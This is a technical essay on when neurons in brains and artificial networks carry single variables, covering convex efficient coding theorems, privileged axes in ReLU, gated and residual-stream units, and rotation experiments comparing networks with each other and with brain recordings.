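Variables rarely reach a population separately. An object's brightness and size, for example, might both affect many of the same input neurons. Theorem 1 of *Convex Efficient Coding* covers this case for a non-negative affine autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input from one hidden layer ("affine" means a weighted sum plus a constant). The input is u = As, where s lists the variables and each column of A is the pattern of input activity that one variable produces. The hidden activity is z = W<sub>in</sub>u + b<sub>in</sub>, which can't be negative, and the output W<sub>out</sub>z + b<sub>out</sub> must equal u. Subject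 to this, the network minimises

(average of ‖z‖²) + λ(‖W<sub>in</sub>‖² + ‖W<sub>out</sub>‖²).

According to Theorem 1, each neuron in the optimal network carries at most one variable, and every variable has at least one neuron, if and only if the variables are "tightly scattered". To test for this, subtract each variable's mean and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its lowest value, m<sub>j</sub>, is no further from zero than its highest. Let Σ be the variables' covariance matrix and G = AᵀA the table of dot products between their input patterns. Then calculate

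F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ,

where D is diagonal and D<sub>jj</sub>² = (Σ<sub>jj</sub> + m<sub>j</sub>² + λ(G⁻¹)<sub>jj</sub>) / (λG<sub>jj</sub>). The variables are tightly scattered if their convex hull contains the ellipse {x : xᵀF⁻¹x = 1} and touches it only where a single variable is at an extreme. The test resembles the one for unique tunings, but it applies to the variables instead of the neurons' responses, and the problem determines F completely.

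Overlap between input patterns can cause mixing or prevent it. Suppose two variables each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The combinations (1, −1) and (−1, 1) never occur, and the other seven are equally common. Let λ be 1 and each input pattern have length 1.

- **No overlap.** The ellipse extends 1.13 towards each missing combination, but the data extend only 0.71, so some neurons mix the variables. The difference between the variables never reaches −2, which allows a neuron that carries it to have a low baseline.
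- **A dot product of 0.25 between the input patterns.** The weight cost now favours neurons that carry the variables' sum, because the weights are smallest when the hidden layer has the same overlap as the input. This offsets the advantage of carrying the difference. The ellipse extends only 0.60 towards the missing combinations and fits inside the hull, so the optimal neurons are modular.
- **A dot product of 0.5.** The weight cost dominates, F no longer defines an ellipse, and the neurons mix again. They would do so even if all nine combinations occurred.

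To predict whether neurons will be modular, a researcher therefore needs to know how the variables reach the population, as well as how they vary in the world.

### Neurons that respond nonlinearly

All these results assume that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. Whittington and colleagues omitted this assumption from one theorem in the version of their paper published in 2023. Jacob Zavatone-Veth, who co-authored the work on stimulus symmetries, spotted the error. The corrected version includes a counterexample, a nonlinear mixed code with the same readout cost as the best linear code but half the activity cost.

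Four neurons are enough to build such a code for the square. One carries the positive part of x + y, another its negative part, and the other two carry the positive and negative parts of x − y. None needs a baseline. The average squared activity is 1.33, compared with 2.67 for the modular code with readout weights of the same total size. Splitting x and y into their positive and negative parts would also give 1.33, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer modular neurons.

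Retinal neurons split variables like this, with ON cells responding to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases, so each cell carries a single variable but only half of its range. Dorrell and colleagues calculated that, for a variable I that is never negative and is often zero, a single channel is more efficient than two if the probability that I is zero exceeds ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩, where the brackets denote averages. If I is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever it isn't zero, the threshold is 43%. This could explain why densely active retinal codes use ON and OFF channels while sparse cortical codes do not.

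For nonlinear neurons in general, the evidence for modularity comes from simulations. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on images with a single bright pixel to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden neurons specialised in one variable or the other. The neurons became much more mixed when they removed combinations of the two variables from the corners of the joint range, but not when they removed combinations along the diagonal.

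### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

The entorhinal cortex contains some of the clearest examples of modular neurons. Grid cells fire at places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. Whittington and colleagues trained a model to predict its location, nearby objects and the best action. Separate groups of units resembling the two cell types emerged when objects moved between contexts, but when objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like firing fields shifted towards them.

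Two animal studies published together in 2019 differ in a similar way. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that grid cells' firing fields moved towards rewarded places, so the cells became tuned to both position and reward. William Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grid pattern but left the cells purely spatial.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each group placed the rewards. Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. Butler's group alternated between fixed sites and periods when the animals foraged for randomly placed rewards, so every combination was possible. Position still helped to predict reward, which rules out independence as the explanation. In simulations, a network that tracked its position and its displacement from a reward kept the two in separate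 neurons when some of its training rooms had random rewards, and mixed them when all the rooms had fixed rewards.

The explanation fits both recordings, but it came after them, and other differences between the experiments might also explain the results. For example, the animals whose grid cells warped ran between rewards along stereotyped routes. A stronger test would repeat Boccara's task with occasional random rewards and check whether the warping disappears. Defenders of the theory would need to specify in advance how many random rewards are enough, because otherwise they could explain away persistent warping by saying the rewards were too rare to matter.

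*Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* found no clear bias towards the goal zone in the firing of neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex and the adjacent parasubiculum. This only weakly supports separate coding of space and reward, because a neuron could combine position with distance from the goal without firing more at the goal itself.

Many other entorhinal neurons appear to respond to several variables, such as position, heading and speed. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues accept that many of them do, but warn that some may be tuned to a single variable that the experimenter left out. They simulated an animal tracking three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron carried the position of one object. The neurons for the third object appeared to respond to both of the others when the experimenter knew about only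 those two.

### Why grid cells come in modules

Grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in one module share a lattice, shifted to different positions, while cells in another module have a lattice with a different spacing. The theory offers a reason why a single cell doesn't combine two spacings.

A neuron can also carry equal parts of two waves instead of two lattices, (cos ω<sub>1</sub>t + cos ω<sub>2</sub>t)/√2. If two neurons carried these parts separately, their squared baselines would add up to 1. When one frequency is twice the other, the faster wave is at its highest whenever the slower one is at its lowest, so the shared neuron's squared baseline is only 0.63, and sharing is more efficient. With a ratio of 2 to 3 the figure is 1.34, and with an irrational ratio it is 2, because the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to reaching their lowest points together. Dorrell, Hsu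 and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks mix the two frequencies if one is an integer multiple of the other and should separate them if the ratio is irrational. For other fractions, such as 2 to 3, they proved separation only in limited cases and relied on simulations for the rest.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues applied the test for unique tunings to two simulated grid cells from different modules. The cells passed unless one lattice frequency was close to an integer multiple of the other. In that case, the researchers found a rotation that produced two different tuning curves without making any activity negative.

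Recordings support the existence of separate modules. In 2012, Hanne Stensola and colleagues reported modules in rats with an average spacing ratio of about 1.4 between neighbours, which is far from an integer. However, two successive steps of 1.4 give a ratio of about 2, so modules two steps apart could be close to an integer ratio, where the theory predicts mixing. They might still stay separate if their lattices are oriented differently, because the test depends on the direction of the waves as well as their frequency. Recordings from such pairs would test the theory more severely than recordings from neighbours.

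The theory also doesn't explain the lattice. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts which variables should have their own neurons but not the shape of those neurons' tuning curves.

### Inferring the algorithm from the tuning

Whittington and Dorrell use these ideas to defend single-neuron analysis. They argue that a few biological constraints, especially non-negative firing and limited energy, affect both which algorithm a network learns and how its individual neurons respond. If each plausible algorithm leads to a characteristic tuning, a researcher can infer the algorithm from the tuning. They cite dopamine neurons, whose responses helped show that the brain learns from errors in its predictions of reward.

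Their worked example is a "twisted" exclusive-or task devised by Devon Jarvis and colleagues. The inputs are the four points (1, 1, Δ), (1, −1, −Δ), (−1, 1, −Δ) and (−1, −1, Δ), and the network must give one answer for the first and last points and another for the middle two. The first two coordinates alone form the ordinary exclusive-or problem. The third coordinate is enough to determine the answer, but its signal is weak if Δ is small.

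A ReLU network with one hidden layer can use two neurons to read the third coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. It can also use four neurons, each responding to one of the points. The smallest sum of squared weights is 4/Δ for the two-neuron solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-neuron solution.

| Δ | Two neurons | Four neurons | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.00 | 5.33 | Four neurons |
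| 0.82 | 4.90 | 4.90 | Neither |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.62 | Two neurons |

The costs are equal when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82. A researcher who recorded the hidden neurons could easily tell which solution the network had learned, but not why it had learned that one, because Jarvis and colleagues derived the same threshold from how quickly the network learns each solution, without considering energy.

A population theorist could reply that this example doesn't require analysing single neurons. In the two-neuron solution, points with the same answer evoke identical responses, so Q has rank 2. In the four-neuron solution, the responses to all four points are perpendicular to one another, so Q has rank 4. Rotating the hidden units would mix their tuning curves but preserve this difference.

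Whittington and Dorrell's other main example has a similar weakness. Grid cells and place cells look very different individually, but principal component analysis of each population's activity as an animal explores a room gives similar pictures. They concede that this comparison is "slightly a straw man", because recording in more than one environment would reveal a difference between the populations too. They claim only that single neurons provide useful evidence about the algorithm, not that studying them is the only way to find it.

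The theorem on unique tunings supports this modest claim. When tunings are unique, Q and the tuning curves in principle contain the same information, apart from the order of the neurons. But an electrode measures the curves directly, while working them out from Q can be extremely hard. If the tunings aren't unique, they contain extra detail that the optimum doesn't determine, and a researcher could easily mistake that detail for a clue to the algorithm.

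Working backwards also requires a good idea of the task and of how the brain penalises activity. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", and most of their examples come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. They say that researchers don't know the algorithm for vision and often don't know the task. No one knows exactly how the brain penalises activity either, and a different penalty could make a different code optimal.

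## Whether artificial networks meet the conditions that fix their neurons

Unlike a brain, an artificial network has an objective written into its training code, and researchers can record every unit's response to any input. They can therefore check each premise of the uniqueness theorem. Trained networks usually fail several of them. Their native axes might still not be arbitrary, because the theorem's conditions are only sufficient, and a network's nonlinearities, penalties and training algorithm can also single out particular axes.

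| Premise | ReLU unit | Gated MLP neuron | Residual-stream coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity is never negative | Yes | No | No |
| The network is at the optimum, with activity or weight costs | Weight costs common, activity costs rare, optimum not assured | Same | Same |
| Only one Q is optimal | Not with weight costs alone | Unproved | Unproved |
| There are enough units | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
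| Responses are spread widely enough | Possible, and testable | Irrelevant if activity can be negative | Irrelevant if activity can be negative |

### Units that can go negative

ReLU units meet the first premise by construction, but it only restricts rotation if the units sometimes output zero. Two ReLU units that are active for every input behave like linear units. A real ReLU layer could, for example, rotate the population that responded with (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) by 18.4 degrees just by rotating the units' weights and constants. However, the theorem allows any non-negative responses, while each unit in a ReLU layer can only apply a ReLU to one weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU population that fails the scattering test may therefore still have no rotated version that the layer could produce.

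Many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.17. A GELU unit whose typical responses are 3 or 4 comes close to meeting the premise.

Gated MLP neurons, which are common in recent language models, do not meet the conditions. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth function, and multiplies the results. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) analyses the SwiGLU version alongside ReLU networks. In that version, the activity is SiLU(w·x + b)(z·x + c), where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>). If the first sum is 2 and the second is −3, the activity is 1.76 × −3, or −5.3. Reversing the signs of z, c and the neuron's output weights would reverse its tuning curve without changing the network's output or its squared weights. So the tuning of a gated neuron is at best unique up to its sign.

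Gated neurons that share a gate can be rotated more freely. Suppose two of them have a gate value of 1.76 and second sums of 3 and 1. A 45-degree rotation changes the second sums to 1.41 and 2.83. The network can produce these by rotating the two neurons' weights z and constants c, and can compensate by adjusting the output weights. Every squared penalty stays the same. If the gates differ, a mixture of two gated neurons is generally not a gated neuron, so the architecture rules out most rotations even though the activity can be negative.

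Residual-stream coordinates have neither protection. They are sums that can take either sign, and no nonlinearity acts on them separately.

### Whether the costs leave one optimal Q

Dorrell and colleagues' argument holds only if all optimal networks share the same Q. They cite a 2025 analysis of linear networks by Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe, which shows that this condition can fail badly.

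For example, a network with two hidden units must reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any invertible matrix of input weights works if the output weights are its inverse. One network might have the hidden responses (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a dot product of 0. Another might have (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44), with a dot product of 0.9, and a third (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.44), with a dot product of −0.9. All three compute the same function, but someone who looked only at the dot products in Q would conclude that the first network treats the inputs as unrelated, the second as nearly identical and the third as nearly opposite.

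Penalising squared weights removes this freedom. The squared input and output weights sum to 4 in the first network and 12.5 in each of the others, and no other Q gives a sum of 4. According to Dorrell and colleagues, Braun's group found a unique Q when training penalises the output weights together with either the activity or the input weights. Individual neurons' tunings can still vary, because rotating the first network's hidden layer leaves the sum at 4.

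ReLU networks are harder to analyse. For a wide ReLU layer, Dorrell and colleagues list output weights and some activity penalties as convex costs, but they list input weights only for layers without a ReLU. Ordinary weight decay, the standard penalty in deep learning, penalises both sets of weights. Dorrell and colleagues' side-by-side construction extends to this case, because the combined network's squared input weights are the average of those of the two original networks. The problem is therefore still convex, but it need not be strictly convex, and if it isn't, more than one Q can be optimal.

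Suppose a ReLU network with a single input x must output 0, 0, 1 and 3 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, using the smallest possible sum of squared weights, excluding biases. One solution has two units, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), each with an output weight of 1. Another has one unit, 1.41 × ReLU(x − 1.5), with an output weight of 1.41. Both fit the data perfectly, and their squared weights sum to 4. This is the minimum, because the slope of the output has to rise by at least 2, and each unit of increase adds at least 2 to the sum. But when x is 3, the squared activity is 5 in the first network and 4.5 in the second, so their Qs differ, and they have no tuning curve in common.

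Adding a small penalty on squared activity would break the tie in favour of the single unit, whose squared activity over the four inputs is 5 instead of 6. Such penalties are unusual in practice. Training also stops when the loss is low enough or the budget runs out, so the resulting network may not be the best possible one. For layers deep inside a network, there is no comparable proof of convexity.

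### Too few units

The convexity argument requires at least as many units as stimuli. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) mentions vision transformers with 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, more than 400 for every neuron in such a layer. Language models are even further from meeting the requirement.

A network with fewer units still qualifies if the best unrestricted population would fit into the units it has. Language models may not meet this condition. In the toy models that Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied, networks stored more features than they had units, which caused some interference between features. A network that does this would probably use extra units if it had them.

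Dorrell and colleagues suggest replacing the limit on the number of units with a limit on the sum of Q's singular values, which keeps the problem convex. But Q is a matrix of dot products, so that sum equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the total squared activity. The substitute is therefore another activity penalty and doesn't guarantee that the solution fits into a given number of units.

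The last premise is the easiest for ReLU units to meet. Units that output zero for most inputs are likely to pass at least the pairwise check, and a large network's training set produces far more combinations of responses than any brain recording contains.

### Other sources of special axes

Training methods whose effects change under rotation can make a network's native axes special without any limit on negative activity, but they don't always favour selective units. Suppose a tone evokes the response (1, 0) in two units, and a later unit reads it with the weights (1, 0). After a 45-degree turn, both the response and the weights are (0.71, 0.71). A penalty on absolute activity favours the original code, in which one unit is dedicated to the tone. Dropout, a training method that silences randomly chosen units, favours the turned code. If it silences each unit half the time and doubles the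 survivors, the variance of the readout is 1 for the original code and 0.5 for the turned one, because the turned readout draws on both units.

A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately also distinguishes the axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with small autoencoders trained to reproduce images. One had a hidden layer of 24 units, but Bird applied the nonlinear function tanh along 48 directions, most of which were not the units' axes. The rest of the set-up treated all directions as equally as possible, with starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, gradient descent with momentum, and no normalisation or regularisation.

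Bird then swept a cone about 26 degrees from centre to edge through the planes spanned by pairs of these directions and counted the activity vectors inside it. The vectors clustered around the directions of the tanh rather than the ordinary axes after training, but showed no such clustering before it. The peaks reached around 90% of the images in some planes and were close to zero in many others. The experiment is good evidence that the nonlinearity alone can determine where activity concentrates, but it doesn't test whether a second network would use the same direction for the same content.

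Nonlinearities can't explain special axes in the residual stream, because none acts on its individual coordinates. The leading explanation is the training algorithm Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the gradient's sign. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 1), plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 4 to 1, but Adam changes both equally. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient for the same network becomes (2.12, 3.54), and Adam again changes both weights equally. In the original axes, this step is (1.41, 0) instead of (1, 1). The direction in which Adam moves the network therefore depends on the axes used to describe it.

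Plain gradient descent does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes. If the starting weights and the architecture favour no direction, every rotated version of a trained network is as likely as the original, so training can't systematically single out the coordinate axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes of the uneven axes they found in the residual stream, and provisionally attributed them to the Adam optimiser. In 2024 Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained small language models with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, and found strongly uneven axes only with Adam.

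This explains why some coordinates have unusually large values, but not what those coordinates respond to. Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate, and the argument does not imply that two training runs will end with the same set of tuning curves.

### When linear similarity makes units match

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem addresses whether two networks must contain the same units. It assumes that the networks are already similar in a loose sense and derives a stricter similarity between their units. It doesn't require either network to be optimal or to have a penalty on its activity.

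The theorem concerns pre-activations, the weighted sums that units compute before the nonlinearity. Two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at a layer if a one-to-one affine map converts A's pre-activations into B's for every input. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A can be matched to a different unit in B whose pre-activation is a fixed multiple of the first unit's. The multiple can be any nonzero number for ReLU units, but it must be 1 for units that use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU given by log(1 + e<sup>t</sup>).

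A ReLU unit provides a "used" axis if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs in the data and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. Each counted unit must also switch on or off at a place where no other counted unit does. Yamins and Nayebi proved that if networks A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used axis in the earlier layer of A has its own matching axis in B.

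The proof relies on the bend where a ReLU switches between zero and a rising line. Suppose A has two units with pre-activations x and y, and B has two with 0.71(x − y) and 0.71(x + y). The networks are weakly aligned at this layer because B's pre-activations are a rotation of A's. If y stays at 1 while x rises from −1 to 1, A's first unit outputs zero until x reaches 0 and then starts to rise, so any output that depends on it bends at x = 0. B's units switch only at x = 1 and x = −1, so between those points everything B passes to its next layer is a straight line, whatever its output weights. No affine map can turn a straight line into a bent one, so the networks can't also be weakly aligned at the next layer.

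The general argument has the same form. When the data cross the point where a used unit of A switches, the slope of A's next layer jumps. The affine map to B's next layer is one-to-one, so it can't reduce a non-zero jump to zero, and B must bend at the same place. But B can bend only where one of its units has a pre-activation of zero, so that unit and A's unit reach zero on the same set of inputs. Both pre-activations are affine functions of the same variables, so having the same zero set makes them multiples of each other. Softplus has no kink, so the proof for softplus units compares patterns of curvature instead.

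The last part of the theorem counts the matches. Let m(ε) be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given architecture can bring its loss down to ε or less, and let d be the width of A's layer. If A reaches that loss, then

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d,

where AxisAlign is the fraction of A's units with a partner. If a task requires at least 300 used axes in a layer of 1,000 units, at least 30% of the units must match. The theorem doesn't constrain the other 700, unless A happens to use some of them too.

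In the theorem, the matching comes from the weak alignment of the two layers, and task difficulty affects only the count. Yamins and Nayebi, however, summarise the result by saying that hard tasks cause privileged axes.

### How much the two assumptions demand

Exact weak alignment is rare in practice. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Imran Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers trained from different random starts. These networks were quite close to linearly equivalent before each nonlinearity, but not exactly so, and were much further from equivalence after it. This larger difference is consistent with the theorem, because it suggests that the nonlinearities have a real effect.

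When alignment is inexact, Yamins and Nayebi subtract a penalty from the bound. To find the maximum number of required axes that may fail to match, they divide the combined alignment error by a constant, κ, and square the result. If the error is 10 times κ, up to 100 axes can fail, and the guarantee in the example falls from 30% to 20%. It reaches zero when the error is about 17 times κ. They prove that κ is positive for any suitably bounded family of networks but don't calculate it, so the bound can't yet be calculated for a real pair of networks.

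In some cases κ must be tiny. Suppose two networks compute x² + y² for points inside a circle of radius 1. Network A has 100 ReLU units that bend at evenly spaced values of x and 100 that bend at evenly spaced values of y. Network B has the same arrangement along the two diagonals, which works because x² + y² is also the sum of the squares of the diagonal coordinates. The hidden pre-activations satisfy weak alignment exactly, since all of them are affine functions of x and y. The outputs differ by at most 0.0002, yet each unit in A is tuned to a direction 45 degrees from the nearest direction in B.

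Making the task harder by demanding a smaller error doesn't fix the directions in this example. It forces both networks to use more units, but each can keep its own pair of directions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the outputs never agree exactly. But it counts against Yamins and Nayebi's suggestion that, for hard tasks, it hardly matters whether researchers compare networks by linear similarity or unit by unit. If the task has a symmetry that leaves the directions undetermined, two networks can have almost perfect linear similarity while their units match badly.

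Yamins and Nayebi also address why two networks would be linearly similar at many layers. They prove that in "minimal" networks, where each unit's contribution can be told apart from the rest, weak alignment at the final layer forces the units of the layer before to match. That layer is then weakly aligned too, and the process repeats back towards the input. They call this zippering. It can fail only for a set of weights with zero volume among all possible weights. Failures would therefore be negligible if training picked weights at random, but it doesn't, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a bias towards the exceptional weights.

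Errors can also grow from the final layer back to earlier ones. If an error of e at the final layer could double at each layer, then five layers back the bound for a 1,000-unit layer would be 1 − 102e² at a matching accuracy of 90%. This would guarantee nothing unless e were below about 0.1.

The hard-task assumption is just as difficult to check, because nobody has measured m(ε) for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi expect m(ε)/d to be "often not tiny", mainly because larger language models keep achieving lower losses, which suggests that networks use the added capacity. This is reasonable evidence that extra units help, but m(ε) is the minimum number of units a network needs to reach a given loss. Pruning experiments would provide more direct evidence. If someone could remove 600 units from a layer of 1,000 and retrain the network to the same loss, m(ε) would be at most 400. The result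 would depend on the loss chosen, since a looser target needs fewer units.

### What a match leaves open

Two matched ReLU units can have quite different tuning curves. For example, network A could output ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), and network B could output ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1. Their outputs are identical for every x. When x is 2, A gives 2 + 0 and B gives 0 + 1 + 1. The pre-activations in B are those in A multiplied by −1, so the networks count as strongly aligned. But A's first unit is active when x is positive, and the matching unit in B is active when x is negative. The theorem fixes the point at which a ReLU unit switches, but not the side on which it is active. The softplus version of the theorem excludes such reversals by assuming that no group of units can cancel in this way.

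Like the uniqueness theorem, the guarantee also excludes duplicate units. Two ReLU units that switch at the same place can be merged into one by adding their contributions, so they don't count as separate units in the theorem. If their pre-activations are opposite, their kinks can even cancel, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Each unit would have a clear tuning curve, but together they would pass only a linear function to the next layer, so a researcher studying them one at a time would describe a nonlinearity that the network doesn't use.

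Networks with strongly aligned axes can also differ in Q if one contains copies of the other's units. Replacing a network's tone unit with four copies, each with a quarter of the output weight, leaves its function and axes unchanged but raises the total squared activity for the tone from 1 to 4. Marvin Theiss and colleagues catalogued changes of this kind in 2026, including adding, duplicating and rescaling units. Yamins and Nayebi use their analysis to show that networks with matching axes can have very different Qs. Dorrell and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from populations with the same Q, the case in which penalties on activity and weights are needed.

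Yamins and Nayebi prove that the matching extends to transformer MLP neurons with ReLU or softplus nonlinearities, and they outline a possible proof for GELU neurons. Under further conditions, they prove that it also extends to whole attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in a text. Any extension to gated neurons would have to deal with neurons that share a gate, because rotating these neurons leaves the block's input and output unchanged.

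Residual-stream coordinates are a proven exception. In an idealised transformer that allows any invertible change of axes in the stream, almost every such change gives a second network that is exactly weakly aligned with the first but shares no coordinate with it. Yamins and Nayebi therefore argue that the stream is the wrong place to look for matching units. They prove only that matching isn't guaranteed there, which is compatible with Adam making some axes special.

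Even a unit that the task fixes does not necessarily respond to a variable that people would name. Kumar trained two-layer ReLU networks from 50 different sets of random weights on the function SiLU(X<sub>1</sub>)X<sub>2</sub>, which depends on only two directions in the input. Kumar scored how well each network had learned both directions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 training steps, while the loss had barely changed. Many individual units still responded to mixtures of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>.

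A network that computes SiLU(X<sub>1</sub>)X<sub>2</sub> must mix the two variables in some of its hidden units. If every hidden unit responded to X<sub>1</sub> alone or X<sub>2</sub> alone, the output would be a function of X<sub>1</sub> plus a function of X<sub>2</sub>. Adding the outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and subtracting those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives zero for any such sum, but 2 for SiLU(X<sub>1</sub>)X<sub>2</sub>. Kumar proved more generally that for certain functions some error always remains if the units are confined to one set of perpendicular axes, even when those axes need not match the named variables. Two networks that solved such a task could match unit for unit and still have mixed-selective units among those they shared.

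## Experiments that rotate a network's units

Nobody can yet calculate Yamins and Nayebi's bound for real networks, but experiments can test directly whether a layer's units match something outside the network better than rotated axes do.

### How the test works

The test compares a source, which is the layer under study, with a target, which can be another network, a brain recording or a list of features such as how pleasant each word is. In the version that de Varda and colleagues use, the researcher records the responses of both to the same stimuli and sets some of the stimuli aside. Using the rest, the researcher pairs each target unit with the source unit that correlates with it most strongly. The score is the average correlation between paired units on the stimuli set aside. With hundreds of source units to choose from, some would correlate with any target by chance, and scoring on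 separate stimuli keeps those chance matches from inflating the result.

The researcher then applies a random rotation to the source responses, chooses partners from scratch, and recalculates the score. Partial rotations show whether the score falls gradually. Finally, a computer searches for the rotation with the highest score to estimate the best that any set of perpendicular axes could achieve.

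Suppose the source and the target are both the original tone-and-flash code, and ignore the division of the stimuli. Each target unit correlates perfectly with a source unit, so the score is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, each target unit's best correlation with a source unit is 0.87, ignoring sign. The score has fallen by only 13% even though the tunings have changed completely, so a small drop in the score doesn't mean that the tunings changed only a little.

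If native and rotated axes score the same, the native axes are arbitrary for that target. If the native axes score as well as the best rotation, and random rotations score worse, no other axes would match the target's units more closely. De Varda and colleagues call such axes canonical, and use "partially canonical" for native axes that beat random rotations but fall short of the best one. If all three scores are equal, the test is uninformative because the choice of axes doesn't affect the match.

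A random rotation of a large layer mixes every unit with every other, so the test doesn't show whether single units are special or only small groups of them. Suppose a layer has 384 pairs of units, and each pair responds to its own circular variable with a cosine and a sine wave. A second network has the same pairs but different preferred directions. In the native axes, each unit in the second network has an average correlation of 0.90 with its best match in the first, because one of the two waves in the corresponding pair is always within 45 degrees of it, ignoring sign. After a random rotation of all 768 units in the first network, the best correlation is only about 0.12. The native axes would look strongly privileged even though the preferred directions within each pair are arbitrary. Rotating units only within their pairs would show that these directions are arbitrary.

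The test also doesn't measure the scattering condition. It allows rotated responses to be negative, and it uses correlations, which ignore each unit's average level, even though the theorem on unique tunings depends on that level. Two networks that solve different problems could each have unique tunings and share none of them. Two networks trained with Adam might share axes even if their activity can be negative.

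### Random directions and counted concepts

Early rotation experiments tested whether people could interpret what units and directions responded to, and their results disagreed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most excited individual units in image classifiers with the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. Both sets seemed to have recognisable themes. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning was in the layer's activation space as a whole, and that individual units were no better for inspecting it than random directions.

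In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced this visual judgement with a count. Their method, Network Dissection, uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. It finds the image regions where a unit is most active and measures how much they overlap with each outlined concept. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds a threshold, and the layer's score is the number of different concepts with a detector. When Bau and colleagues gradually rotated a layer of the image classifier AlexNet, the score fell steeply. The rotation preserved the layer's information and its usefulness for classification, but fewer of the rotated layer's axes corresponded to the outlined concepts.

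The results can differ because Szegedy's group looked only at the top images. Suppose one unit's response is 10 for each of the 20 clearest pictures of dogs and 5 for each of 200 other dog pictures, and a second unit's response is 6 for each of 100 pictures of wheels. The response along an axis halfway between the two units is 7.1 for the clearest dogs, 4.2 for the wheels and 3.5 for the other dogs. The top 20 images for this axis are all dogs, so it looks like a dog detector, but the next 100 are all wheels, which would show up in a test that included more images.

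The scoring rules also differ. A person looking for any shared theme can usually find one, whereas Network Dissection accepts only concepts on its list and counts each once. If a rotation produced 50 axes that all looked like dog detectors, the layer would score only one concept. A unit that responds reliably to something without a name scores nothing. Comparing one network with another avoids that problem.

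### Soft matching in image networks and brains

Khosla and Williams wanted to compare the tunings of networks of different sizes. The simple method of matching each unit to its most similar partner favours wide networks. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y, and a third network, Z, contains copies of all six. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so Z appears identical to both networks, even though X and Y are completely different from each other.

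Soft matching gives every network the same total weight, divided equally among its units. Each unit in X therefore has a weight of 1/3, and each unit in Z has a weight of 1/6. Only half of an X unit's weight can go to its copy in Z, and the other half has to go to units with which it has no correlation. The score is 0.5 between X and Z and between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Y.

Khosla and Williams used this score to compare convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs. They gradually rotated one network of each pair and found that its units matched the other network's best in the native axes and steadily less well as the rotation increased. The result held in early and late layers, across different random starts, for two architectures, and for two sets of training images. At least in these classifiers, training from different starts therefore doesn't just produce the same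 geometry with randomly rotated axes.

They also used soft matching to compare networks with brain scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs. A conventional score, which allows any weighted mixture of network units to predict a brain response, was similar across networks and brain areas. Under soft matching, convolutional networks resembled the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition, more than transformers did, and every object classifier matched this stream better than it matched the two other visual streams tested. These differences agree with what the brain areas are thought to do, which is some evidence that comparing tunings detects something real that flexible comparisons miss.

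Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to hearing and to several kinds of brain data in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes between individual people or animals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that privileged axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and help generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The need for fewer active neurons is close to Barlow's second dogma. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues, it found that the native axes of sensory cortex and vision networks are much closer to the best rotation than those of language models.

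An image classifier's units match the brain's better before rotation than after it. This counts against explaining the brain's consistent axes solely by evolution. Evolution might have provided neurons for faces, places and food because these matter to people, which would explain the axes without reference to coding. But faces and food have no such importance for an image classifier.

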